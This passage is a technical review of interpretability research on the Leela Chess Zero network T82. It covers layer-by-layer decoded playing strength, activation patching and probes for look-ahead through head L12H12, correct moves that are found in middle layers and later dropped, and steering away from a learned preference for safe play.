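The last step is by far the largest in probability, but in log-odds it is a rise of 1.6, smaller than the rises at layer 6 (3.1) and layer 8 (2.2), which barely show in the percentages. The log-odds rise by an average of 0.9 per layer over the whole climb. By the definition used here, the last step is not a jump in log-odds but part of an uneven climb that began by layer 6.

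Much of the last step also comes from a fall in the probability of a rival move, the pawn check gxf7+. It was the most probable move from layer 6 to layer 12 and still had 20% after layer 13, but only 1.5% at the end. In that last layer, Qe8+ gained 3.6 logits relative to gxf7+ but only 0.6 relative to Qd7, a quiet queen move that had been out of contention since the input, so the biggest change was to gxf7+. Layer 14 may have computed why gxf7+ is bad, or applied a result from earlier layers.

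In the second puzzle, Black sacrifices a knight with Ng3+, which forces White's h-pawn to capture, and Rh6 is then mate. The lens decodes mostly queen moves from the input, then greedy captures, and by layer 9 its top move is a queen check on g1 that loses the queen. Ng3+ is the top move at layers 6 to 8 and again at layer 11. At layer 12 it has a probability of 28%, behind Rh6 at 52%, but it then rises to 49% and finally 88%.

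The favoured move, Rh6, is the mating move played one turn too early. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network favours this rook lift because it pins the h-pawn and threatens the king along the h-file. The preference could also come from the later mate, because the head scores Rh6 from the same two squares whether the rook moves now or after the sacrifice. If the network stores "the rook mates on h6" on those squares, the lens might well show a high probability for playing Rh6 at once. The printed probabilities aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

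In log-odds, Ng3+ rose by 2.0 at the last layer, about twice its largest rise at any layer from 6 to 13, so some of the jump remains. Its early changes were larger, with a gain of 3.8 between layers 4 and 5 just after a loss of 3.0. The policy in this puzzle also became much more concentrated at the last layer, unlike in the median position. Its entropy fell from the equivalent of about 7.5 equally likely moves after layer 13 to about 2.2 after layer 14, and the combined probability of three rival moves fell from 31% to less than 1%.

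In the third puzzle, the correct move, the queen capture Qxe8+, already had a probability of 51% after layer 0, and only the pawn capture bxc3 ever overtook it after that. Layer 14 still raised Qxe8+ from 54% to 89%, an increase of 1.9 in log-odds. Such a large late increase would not be expected for a move favored this early if late layers raised a move's probability because they had just calculated why it wins. The other three puzzles fit the same pattern.

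| Winning move | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network | Log-odds gained in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng3+, knight sacrifice | 39% | 28% | 49% | 88% | 2.0 |
| Qe8+, queen sacrifice | 16% | 16% | 22% | 59% | 1.6 |
| Qxe8+, favoured early | 78% | 75% | 54% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Nd6+, knight fork | 2% | 2% | 24% | 65% | 1.8 |
| Ng6+, another knight sacrifice | 35% | 53% | 33% | 71% | 1.6 |
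| Bh2+, bishop sacrifice | 23% | 51% | 67% | 93% | 1.9 |

In all six positions, layer 14 adds between 1.6 and 2.0 to the log-odds of the winning move, whether that move had been the most likely since the start or had a probability of only 2% two layers before the end. This looks more like a final step common to many positions than the discovery of six different combinations. In five of the six, the winning move was already ranked first after layer 13, so a player that always picks the top-ranked move would have played it without layer 14. The 598 Elo points come from positions where the top move changes, so the rise in these plots mostly does not account for them.

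These six puzzles are a small sample, chosen as illustrations, and all of them are successes. When T82 solves a puzzle in its middle layers but then gets it wrong, the last layer often pushes the correct move down.

The knight fork is the best evidence that something new happens in the late layers. From layer 5 to layer 12, the log-odds of Nd6+ stayed between −5.3 and −3.6. They then rose by 3.0 at layer 13 and by another 1.8 at layer 14. The jump is therefore still large in log-odds, at least compared with the changes in the middle layers. At layer 13 a second check by the same knight, Nf6+, went from 0.02% to 11%, an even bigger rise in log-odds. The two moves share an origin vector, so a single change on the knight's square could have raised both. Perhaps layer 13 added the information that moving this knight uncovers an attack by the piece behind it, or perhaps it calculated both lines.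 The curve shows that something changed at layer 13, but not where the information was before.

### Is the late gain late calculation?

The rating of a player decoded from one of T82's layers measures only what the output head can extract from that layer's state, so the Elo series does not establish when T82 calculates. The series is consistent with T82 using rules of thumb in the early layers, making little progress in the middle, and calculating in the last three. The late phase also stands out most on hard tactical puzzles, where calculation should help most.

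The player decoded from layer 10 has a rating of 1082. This is only a lower bound on what the network has worked out by then, because the decoded player misses anything the head can't yet use. The lens does decode something real, since a garbled readout would be unlikely to progress from captures to checks to sacrifices in such a sensible order. However, play could also be weak but sensible if the head could read only the simple part of the state. This possibility is more than theoretical, because there is evidence that T82 represents future moves well before the last layers.

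The 598-point gain at layer 14 is even harder to interpret. Training adjusted all the layers together and rewarded only the final output, so the player decoded after layer 13 lacks a part that the earlier layers were trained to work with. Its weakness shows that the missing part matters, but not whether that part calculates, transfers or compares candidate moves.

The policy head reads only two squares for each move, so the attention step of layer 14 is the last chance to bring in information from other squares. The feed-forward step that follows processes each square separately. According to Sandmann and colleagues, its output is far larger than that of the feed-forward step in any earlier layer. They see this as a sign that the network consolidates its features there, as language models seem to do, and that the step plays a dominant part in reshaping the policy. If most of the 598 points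 come from this step, the necessary information was already on the right squares and only had to be processed there. That would leave little room for following a sequence of moves across the board. But the tournament did not include a player decoded between the two halves of layer 14, so it is not yet known how the points divide between them.

The evidence that new information might arrive is stronger for layers 12 and 13. Together they raise the rating by 553 points, and each has an attention step. The knight fork is also consistent with this. However, the rating would rise in the same way whether attention delivered a finished result or took part in a calculation.

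### How the paper's own reading changed

Sandmann and colleagues released the first version of the paper in August 2025 under the title *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They tested whether a network refines its answer smoothly and found that T82 does not. For comparison, they computed the same rank correlation for three sizes of the language model GPT-2, where it rose almost in a straight line after the first layer. They concluded that chess networks keep changing how they rank moves and converge less steadily than language models.

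The current version keeps the three phases but gives the late layers a different role. It focuses on correct moves that appear in the middle of the network and are then rejected, which it attributes to a learned preference for safe play. On this reading, finding a move and choosing it are separate steps, and the late layers play a large part in the choice. If they can demote a winning sacrifice that earlier layers found, they can presumably also promote one, and the promotion would look like a discovery on the plot. The current version doesn't claim that every late rise works this way, and by its own count, many puzzles are first solved in the late layers. But it makes a sharp late gain in strength much weaker evidence of late calculation than it might have seemed in 2025.

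### An older result that seems to disagree

*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) found a more gradual change across layers in a different kind of chess transformer. The model has the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small. Its input is a list of the squares played so far, two for each move, with no board position, and it predicts the next square. It was trained on games between humans, so like Maia-3 it predicts what people play. Davis and Sukthankar ran it on the first ten moves of 1,000 Lichess games and compared each layer's decoded scores with those of the final layer.

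They found that early layers already identify moves that the final layer ranks highly. In one example, the model had to choose where to move a bishop on c1, and its eventual choice of e3 stood out after layer 2. By layer 9, the median cosine similarity between the decoded scores and the final ones was 92%. In T82, by contrast, the ranking of moves bears little resemblance to the final ranking until about layer 12 of 14.

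Part of this difference probably comes from the task. Players repeat the same opening moves in thousands of games, so a model can memorize them, whereas the puzzles used on T82 are tactical. Once the piece to move is determined, there are also only a few possible squares for it. Cosine similarity is also a more lenient measure, because the scores cover a vocabulary of 77 squares and symbols, most of which make no sense at any given point. Two layers that give similar scores to the entries that make no sense can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank different moves highest.

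The two studies agree more about the best move than they first appear to. Davis and Sukthankar report that several plausible moves often appear early, but that the top one typically emerges in the last three layers. T82 also gains most of its strength in its last three layers. But Davis and Sukthankar's model is predicting the fifth move of an ordinary opening, which is unlikely to require deep calculation. When several moves are almost equally popular, a small change in score is enough to decide which ranks first. Davis and Sukthankar call the function of the last five layers inconclusive and guess that it relates to long-term strategy.

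Sandmann and colleagues have since applied their lens to other Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers and various widths, to check whether these also find and then drop correct moves, and all of them do. The layer-by-layer tournament results still cover only T82.

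## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that the network represents future moves

The players decoded from T82's layers improve little between layers 5 and 11, but their play can't reveal information that the output head is unable to use. Jenner and colleagues looked for such information by changing the state of one square, or one attention weight, and measuring how T82's final choice responded. They used puzzles in which the first move is good only because of the third.

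### Puzzles that a weak network fails

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. A network can guess the answer to many of these from general principles, so they ran every puzzle through Little Demon 2, a Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, and discarded it if that network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They kept only puzzles where T82 gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because a puzzle with two plausible replies has no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

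One objection to this selection is that Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead because they picked positions that call for it. They partly accept this, claiming only that T82 uses look-ahead in some complex positions. The post announcing the paper adds that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Jenner told Daniel Filan (2024) that he guessed some look-ahead always happens, but that it often makes no difference because rules of thumb are already enough to choose the move.

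But the filter alone can't account for the results. It selects positions that T82 solves and a network about 280 times smaller does not, and that rule doesn't favour any square of the board over another. Its clearest side effect is that sacrifices are overrepresented. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, against 47% of the originals, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Most of the effects below are stronger in those puzzles.

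### Small changes that ruin a combination

For the altered positions that patching needs, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate if it passed three tests:

- T82's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
- Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
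- T82's evaluation of the position did not improve much. (If the change leaves the enemy queen hanging, the old move looks worse only because a better one has appeared.)

Jenner and colleagues chose, from the remaining changes, the one that altered Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least. They report that patching from a random other puzzle had made many parts of the network look important, which was uninformative.

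### From h6 to h4 to g6

In one of their puzzles, White has a rook on d4 and a knight that can jump to g6, and Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7. The solution follows the same pattern as Morphy's finish. White plays Ng6+, and Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn. That opens the h-file, and the rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

The altered position differs at h6, a square between h4 and the king. The change is presumably an extra pawn, which would block the rook's check and leave White a knight down without compensation. Jenner and colleagues then ran T82 on the original puzzle and replaced the state of one square at one layer with its state from the altered position. Three squares mattered, one after another through the layers. The layer numbers in the table come from the averages over all puzzles, which show the same sequence.

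| Square | Its part in the puzzle | Where patching it does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| h6 | the square that was altered | early layers |
| h4 | where the rook will give mate | middle layers, especially around 10 and 11 |
| g6 | where the knight lands now | after layer 12 |

Two of these results were predictable. At the input, the two runs differ only at h6, so any early effect must come from there. The output head scores Ng6+ using the knight's current square and g6, so g6 must matter at the end.

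The effect at h4 was surprising because that square is empty on both boards and the head does not read it when scoring Ng6+. Patching h4 can only have an effect if attention has already moved information that depends on h6 to h4, and later layers have then used that information to score the knight move.

Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle. Patching even those squares lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

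The effects behind these averages vary a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. He said that he and his colleagues looked at several of those puzzles and could explain each one away, but conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince anyone else.

Patching also doesn't show what the state of h4 contains. It might encode the finished result that a rook there gives mate, or only that nothing stands between h4 and the king, in which case later layers would still have to compute the mate.

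### One weight in head L12H12

Information stored at h4 has to reach g6 or the knight's square to affect the score of Ng6+. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 attention heads in turn, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. The entry in its attention grid that sets how much the first move's landing square draws on the third move's landing square was often large. In 29.8% of puzzles, it was the largest of the grid's 4,096 entries.

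They then set that entry to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In the knight puzzle, this stops information from moving from h4 to g6 through L12H12. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In the final version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues also report that ablating L12H12 lowers the log-odds of a win by 0.49 in the network's separate estimate of who is winning.

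This is the most direct evidence that T82 carries information from a future move's square to the present one. But the effect is large in only a little over a tenth of puzzles and smaller in the rest, so other heads presumably carry the same kind of information, or the network often does not need it. Where the first and second moves land on different squares, the pattern reverses, and zeroing the 4,095 other entries does more damage than zeroing the one. Such puzzles make up 17% of the filtered set but 53% of the original one. L12H12 therefore seems to specialize, at least partly, in sacrifices.

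### What the rook would do on h4

Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, each named for the piece whose moves its attention grid resembles. They are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. If the network computes what a rook would do on h4, the rook heads are a natural place for that computation, since they connect h4 with the squares a rook could reach from there.

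To test this, they stopped other squares from using information from the third move's landing square, but only in the heads that match the piece that will land there. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting off h4 in all the rook heads, except for its link with d4, so that the network could still represent the rook's move and would lose only its consequences. They measured the effect on puzzles whose solutions run beyond the third move, which leave more to consider after it.

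In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads of other piece types, or cutting off a random square, made little difference. A head that attends along rook lines surely has simpler uses too, as Jenner and colleagues point out, but those uses would not explain why the drop depends on matching the head to the piece that moves later.

The experiment doesn't show when the calculation happens, because it cut rook heads in all layers at once. If the heads in layers 5 to 11 do most of the calculation, the network has calculated the consequences before the late jump. If the heads in layers 12 to 14 matter just as much, some of the calculation happens during the jump. Repeating the experiment a few layers at a time would distinguish these cases.

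### A probe for the third move

The third line of evidence is a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's landing square t₁, it scores every square y on the board as a possible landing square for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h_y is the 768-number state of square y, and U and V are learned matrices that compress each state to 32 numbers. A softmax over the 64 scores gives the prediction. (The original formula also adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't affect the softmax.) A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

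Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. The probes' accuracy at predicting the landing square mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15%.

That comparison shows that the probe can't find the third move without features the network has learned, but the network may not have found the move itself. Trained layers contain many ordinary chess facts, such as which squares a rook can reach and which squares the enemy king can still move to, and a probe might combine these into a prediction that the network never makes. Jenner made a similar point to Filan, saying that with only the probe he would be "pretty worried" about any claim regarding mechanism. He added that subtracting the probe's direction from the network's states often spoiled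 its play, but so did random changes of similar size.

A stricter control gives the baseline the information that the probe might be using. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used this control on a different kind of chess network, which draws its move on an image of the board. The baseline received a description of the position and the true first move, but the trained network's features still predicted both the opponent's reply and the follow-up better. Features from halfway through the network predicted them best. These numbers shouldn't be applied to T82, but the T82 probe has not yet been compared with such a baseline.

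### Up to the seventh move

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the solver's third and fourth. He used the same fine-tuned T82 and the same 22,000 or so puzzles, plus 2,200 new ones with seven-move solutions. (He gives stricter thresholds for the original filter, 5% and 70% in place of 10% and 50%.)

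The effects are smaller for moves further ahead. In seven-move puzzles, the probe is less accurate for each successive move by the solver, and for the seventh move it is only slightly more accurate than a probe on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square has a small but detectable effect. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to the limit of T82's look-ahead.

However, distance matters less than one might expect because the type of position matters so much. Cruz labels puzzles by the squares where the moves land, numbering each new square in order. Morphy's finish and the knight puzzle are both labeled 112 because the reply captures on the first move's square and the third move lands on a different square.

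| Label | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | the opponent captures the piece, and the third move lands elsewhere | strong | L12H12 |
| 123 | three different squares | moderate | none |
| 122 | the third move captures on the square of the reply | weak | none |
| 111 | all three moves land on one square | not separable from the first move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

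The same ordering holds later in the line. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in 11223, where moves three to five follow the 112 pattern, but almost none in 11233, where they follow the 122 pattern. In 11223, L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. In some longer lines, particularly those that don't end in mate, another head, L12H17, carries much of this information instead, and L13H3 plays a smaller part one layer later.

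The evidence that T82 represents a whole line, with both sides' moves, is weaker than the evidence that it represents the solver's next move. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that patching the square of an opponent's reply had much effect of its own, although Cruz's probes could locate replies with high accuracy. Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much representation, or erasing the opponent's best defence may not make the first move look worse, in which case the measurement would miss the reply even if the network represented it.

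### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that T82 may have learned "multi-move patterns" instead of looking ahead. On this view, the network learns in training that Ng6+ tends to work when the king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It then learns the exceptions one by one, such as that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its play just as much, even without it calculating the line.

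Jenner replied that there is a continuum between learning a specific pattern and learning a general algorithm. A network could learn this pattern for these exact squares, or for its mirror image, or it could learn the broader fact that the h7 pawn can't really protect g6 because capturing there exposes the king. Each step applies to more positions, and enough of them would amount to a general algorithm. He placed T82 somewhere in the middle, pointing to attention heads that seem to do the same job over a wide range of positions. The commenter was not persuaded, because he thought looking ahead means finding a combination one has never seen by playing it out, which broadening a pattern could never achieve.

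Cruz says that he cannot tell whether T82 plans or matches sophisticated patterns, and he provides some evidence for each. L12H12 responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five, as a reusable mechanism would. But a few types of puzzle, such as 12334, break the rule he proposes. He also built positions with two different mates in two, which he could not find among four million Lichess puzzles. T82 sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. An algorithm that plays lines out should cope with an unfamiliar arrangement, but a network trained only to win has no strong reason to prefer the quickest mate, so the failure may be harmless.

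This dispute affects how to describe the result on h4 but has little effect on when that result appears. Attention would have to move the information from h4 to g6 whether it came from a calculated mate or from a learned pattern that marks h4 as the key square by layer 10.

### Representing a line and comparing lines

Look-ahead along one line also falls short of search, which considers several lines and compares where they lead. A network might look ahead without searching, by following a single promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line fails. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for search, and their filter excludes most positions where it could be seen, because it requires one clear line.

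Cruz also tested whether T82 represents a second line of moves. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met his criteria: T82 gave substantial probability to each of two first moves, both moves had a predictable reply and follow-up, and the solver's four landing squares were all different. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, T82 often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. L12H12 appeared to carry information back along each line separately.

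So T82 can represent two future lines for one position. The shift towards A is weaker evidence that it compares them, because the probabilities of the two first moves come from the same softmax. Anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's, even if nothing in the network before the output relates the two lines.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. The researchers approximated every attention and feed-forward step with a large set of simpler features, then removed features one at a time to trace which led to a given move. The pathways for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel.

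An unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to showing a comparison. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating sequence, he and his colleagues interfered with one of the two first moves, and T82's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate dropped by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A network would behave this way if it represented that either mate is sufficient. They never found a way to run the test at scale.

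### Does the transfer explain the late jump?

The patching results and the tournament between layers can now be set side by side. Around layers 10 and 11, T82's choice depends heavily on the square where the third move will land. Sandmann and colleagues, who repeated the patching on puzzles that the full network gets wrong, likewise saw this dependence diminish after layer 11. In layer 12, L12H12 carries information from that square to the first move's landing square, which dominates from then on. And layer 12 is where decoded playing strength begins its late climb. (Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as belonging to the "12th layer", but their plots number the layers from 0 to 14, so it is very probably the same layer 12 in both papers.)

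Late transfer predicts this order of events, since the logit lens can't use information on h4 to score Ng6+ until attention moves it to g6. The prediction could have failed, because the architecture guarantees only that the third move's square stops mattering at some point before the output. That could have happened at layer 8 or layer 14, but it happens where the plateau in playing strength ends.

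Still, the match is an inference from two sets of results on different positions. The ratings come from whole games that began with standard openings, while the patching used 2.5% of a collection of puzzles. If the look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions, something else may account for much of the improvement in ordinary play.

The sizes match less well than the timing. Layer 12 accounts for 239 of the 1,151 Elo points that T82 gains after layer 11, while layer 14 accounts for 598. Heads such as L13H3 may move more information after L12H12 has acted, and later layers may have to process the moved information before the output head can read it. In BT4, Lin and colleagues found that the features that matter for a move gradually converge on its origin and landing squares across layers. If T82 works the same way, L12H12 is the most visible part of a process that spans several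 layers.

The individual puzzles in the previous section also give mixed evidence. The knight sacrifice Ng3+ is a 112 ending in mate, the type to which L12H12 responds most. But its decoded probability fell at layer 12, while the probability of the mating move, Rh6, rose above it. The logit of Ng3+ may still have risen, with Rh6 rising faster, but the probability curve shows no sign that helpful information had just arrived. The queen sacrifice Qe8+ fits better. All three moves land on e8, so a result stored on the third move's square is already where the head can read it. The log-odds of Qe8+ climb unevenly from early on, without a distinct late jump.

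Even if the transfer causes the rise at layer 12, the patching doesn't show how complete the result was before the transfer. If h4 held only the fact that the file is clear, layers 12 to 14 would have had to finish the inference, and the multi-move calculation explanation would be partly right.

The missing experiment would make both measurements on the same positions, by setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero and then decoding the network after every layer. If late transfer is right, the rise in the correct move's probability at layers 12 and 13 should shrink in the puzzles where zeroing the entry matters, and a probe reading h4 at layer 11 should be unaffected. Decoding layer 12 twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward step, would also show whether the transferred information is enough to raise the move's probability or the network has to process it first.

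## Leela Chess Zero: correct moves found in middle layers and then dropped

In many puzzles, T82 gives the winning move the highest probability after a middle layer, but later layers replace it with a worse move. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions *forgotten puzzles*. They matter for late jumps because the same layers that lower the winning move's probability in these puzzles raise it in others.

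### A forced mate that falls to 6%

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces mate. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind. Qxf1+ is the top move after every layer from 0 to 13, but the full network's top move is to retreat the queen to c8.

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
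| Qxf1+ (wins) | 46% | 59% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Qc8 (loses) | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37% |

The log-odds of Qc8 rise by 3.6 at layer 13 and by another 3.2 at layer 14. Both rises exceed the 3.0 that made the knight fork in the earlier puzzle look like a late discovery. The fall of Qxf1+ explains about half of the first rise and very little of the second. Qc8 loses, so the last two layers can't have found a winning line behind it, though the same curve for a good move would look like strong evidence of late calculation.

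### Which puzzles count as forgotten

To collect such positions, Sandmann and colleagues started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met these conditions:

- The solution is at least three moves long, and the puzzle is not a mate in one.
- The weak network, Little Demon 2, gives the correct first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%.
- The correct first move is T82's top choice after some intermediate layer but not at the end.
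- T82 gives each of the solver's later moves more than 50% once the game reaches it.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they applied the same filter to puzzles that T82 solves, which gave 23,601.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver's material drops below its starting value at some point. The correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of them, and T82 replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%.

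Being the top move is a crude criterion, for two reasons. First, some puzzles are near-ties. In one, a queen sacrifice counts as dropped because it ends with 35.99% and a pawn move with 36.12%. Second, a move can lead for a poor reason. Qxf1+ already leads after layer 0, where its main rivals are three other captures by the queen, so a simple preference for captures might explain its early lead. So when a move is "found in the middle layers", T82 hasn't necessarily calculated why it wins.

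T82 also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the boards that result from playing different moves, the value head favoured the board after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This test runs the network again on a new board, with the sacrifice already played, so it doesn't show that T82 had identified the correct move from the puzzle position. On the puzzle position, the value head gives an average win probability of 21.6%, below the 36.3% it gives to a loss. On solved puzzles, the average win probability is 63.0%.

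Sandmann and colleagues explain the low win estimate by how the value head is trained. It learns to predict the results of games played by the network and its search, so a low estimate is consistent with a policy that is unlikely to play the winning move. They averaged the win estimates after each legal move, weighted by T82's move probabilities, and got 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. Their explanation is reasonable, but we would also expect a low estimate if the network had not determined that the position was winning.

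### Look-ahead in puzzles that T82 fails

If T82 dropped these moves because its look-ahead failed, the mechanisms that Jenner and colleagues identified should be weak or absent on forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the three main experiments on those puzzles.

They had to change one rule for patching. The original method required an alteration to push the correct move's probability below 10%, but in forgotten puzzles it is often below 10% already, so they instead required the move's log-odds to fall by at least 1. After they removed puzzles in which the squares of interest overlapped, 5,597 remained. The effect of patching moved from the third move's landing square to the first move's, as in solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. This was true of 85.9% of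 the puzzles.

Cutting the single entry in L12H12 that links the two squares had a similar effect to before. It lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, and in 61.6% it did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the puzzle above, it reduced the probability of Qxf1+ from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even the small probability left at the end depended on information from a future move. L12H17 and L13H3 behaved similarly. L11H10 and L11H13, which Cruz had linked to lines where every move lands on one square, showed no visible effect.

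The probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is probably due to lines that are harder to guess from the board. The probes also received the square of the correct first move, a move T82 had not chosen.

These tests show that look-ahead information is present and affects the probability of the correct move, but they don't show that it made that move the top choice in the middle layers. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues cut the L12H12 entry and decoded the policy after layer 13, using the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move led at that point. This is close to the experiment that would settle whether transfer causes late jumps, but it uses puzzles T82 fails and decodes only one layer.

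| What they cut | Correct move loses the lead after layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The most-attended other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The most-attended other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

So in a substantial minority of these puzzles, the decoded lead at layer 13 depends on information carried from the third move's square, as late transfer predicts. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the lead might come from information that travels by those routes or from a rule of thumb about captures and checks.

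### The last feed-forward step

When layer 14 is decoded between its attention and feed-forward steps, the correct move still ranks first in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. By definition, it doesn't rank first in the final output for any of them, so the last feed-forward step displaces it from first place in most cases.

Layer 14's feed-forward step doesn't explain every case, because in the other 36.6% the correct move had already lost the lead. The mate on f1 is a mixed case, since it still led at layer 13 but had already lost most of its probability. After layer 13, the correct move leads in 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles (43.7%). If the 63.4% is also a share of all 8,648, then in at least 19% of the puzzles layer 14's attention step puts the correct move back in the lead and the feed-forward step removes it again, and a curve with a single point for layer 14 would show neither change.

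A feed-forward step can't collect information from other squares, so a new multi-move calculation is unlikely to have caused the drop. However, the step could still complete an inference from information that attention had just gathered.

### Measuring a preference for safety

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the drop to a learned preference for safe play. To measure such preferences, they used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine whose programmers wrote separate formulas for things like king safety and threats. For a concept c and a layer ℓ, the concept preference is

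Δc(ℓ) = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's decoded policy gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. It is the average change in the concept if one picks moves with those probabilities.

Suppose one move makes the player's own king less safe by 0.3 pawns and another makes it safer by 0.2. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of −0.15 for king safety, and a layer that reverses the percentages has a preference of +0.05. (These numbers are invented.)

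On 10,000 positions from games between computers, the policies decoded from the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. In the late layers, they shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift alone doesn't establish a bias. Playing strength rises steeply in the same layers, and in ordinary positions the safer move is often the better one, so more accurate move evaluation could produce the same trend. The measure also uses only the board right after the move, so it rates a sacrifice before the opponent has replied.

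### Steering T82 away from safety

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the preference causes the errors by changing it directly. For each concept and layer, they computed how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final layer's concept preference. They averaged this over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get one direction of 768 numbers. They then added a multiple of that direction to every square's vector during a forward pass, a technique called *activation steering*.

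The best setting reduced T82's emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13. This was a large edit, half as long as a typical state vector. On the 10,000 general puzzles used in the earlier measurements, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The 92.4% comes from choosing the strength on one random half of the puzzles and testing it on the other half, repeated over 200 splits. When the procedure also selected the concept and layer, it selected a safety-related concept in every split. Random directions improved the solve rate much less.

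They then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. They excluded 53 puzzles that also appeared in the general set, and the setting recovered 71.7% of the rest.

This is good evidence that a general change in T82's preferences, without any information about the particular position, is enough to restore most of the dropped moves. The same vector on every square can't provide information about which sacrifice works, so the correct move must already have been close to being chosen.

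It is weaker evidence that the preference is specifically for safety, because a push towards captures and checks would help on puzzles almost regardless of risk. To examine this objection, Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished them better also steered somewhat better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. But the two threat concepts and the opponent's king safety worked better than this relationship predicted. The player's own king safety, arguably the most direct measure of caution, was only slightly above the prediction and helped only in the last layers.

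With steering, T82 also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so steering does more than undo the late rejections that the lens can detect. A higher solve rate on puzzles doesn't mean better play in ordinary games, where there is usually no winning sacrifice to find. The experiments cover only T82 and don't identify the components that implement the preference.

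### What the training target asks for

The drop may also be a result of training. T82 learned to match the visit counts of a search, and that search might have avoided these moves too.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate T82's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The policy is trained to match this distribution of visits, and in 77.5% of puzzles the policy decoded after layer 13 had a lower training loss against it than the final policy did. They guided the search with T82 itself, while the original training data came from an earlier network, but the margin is so large that this probably matters little.

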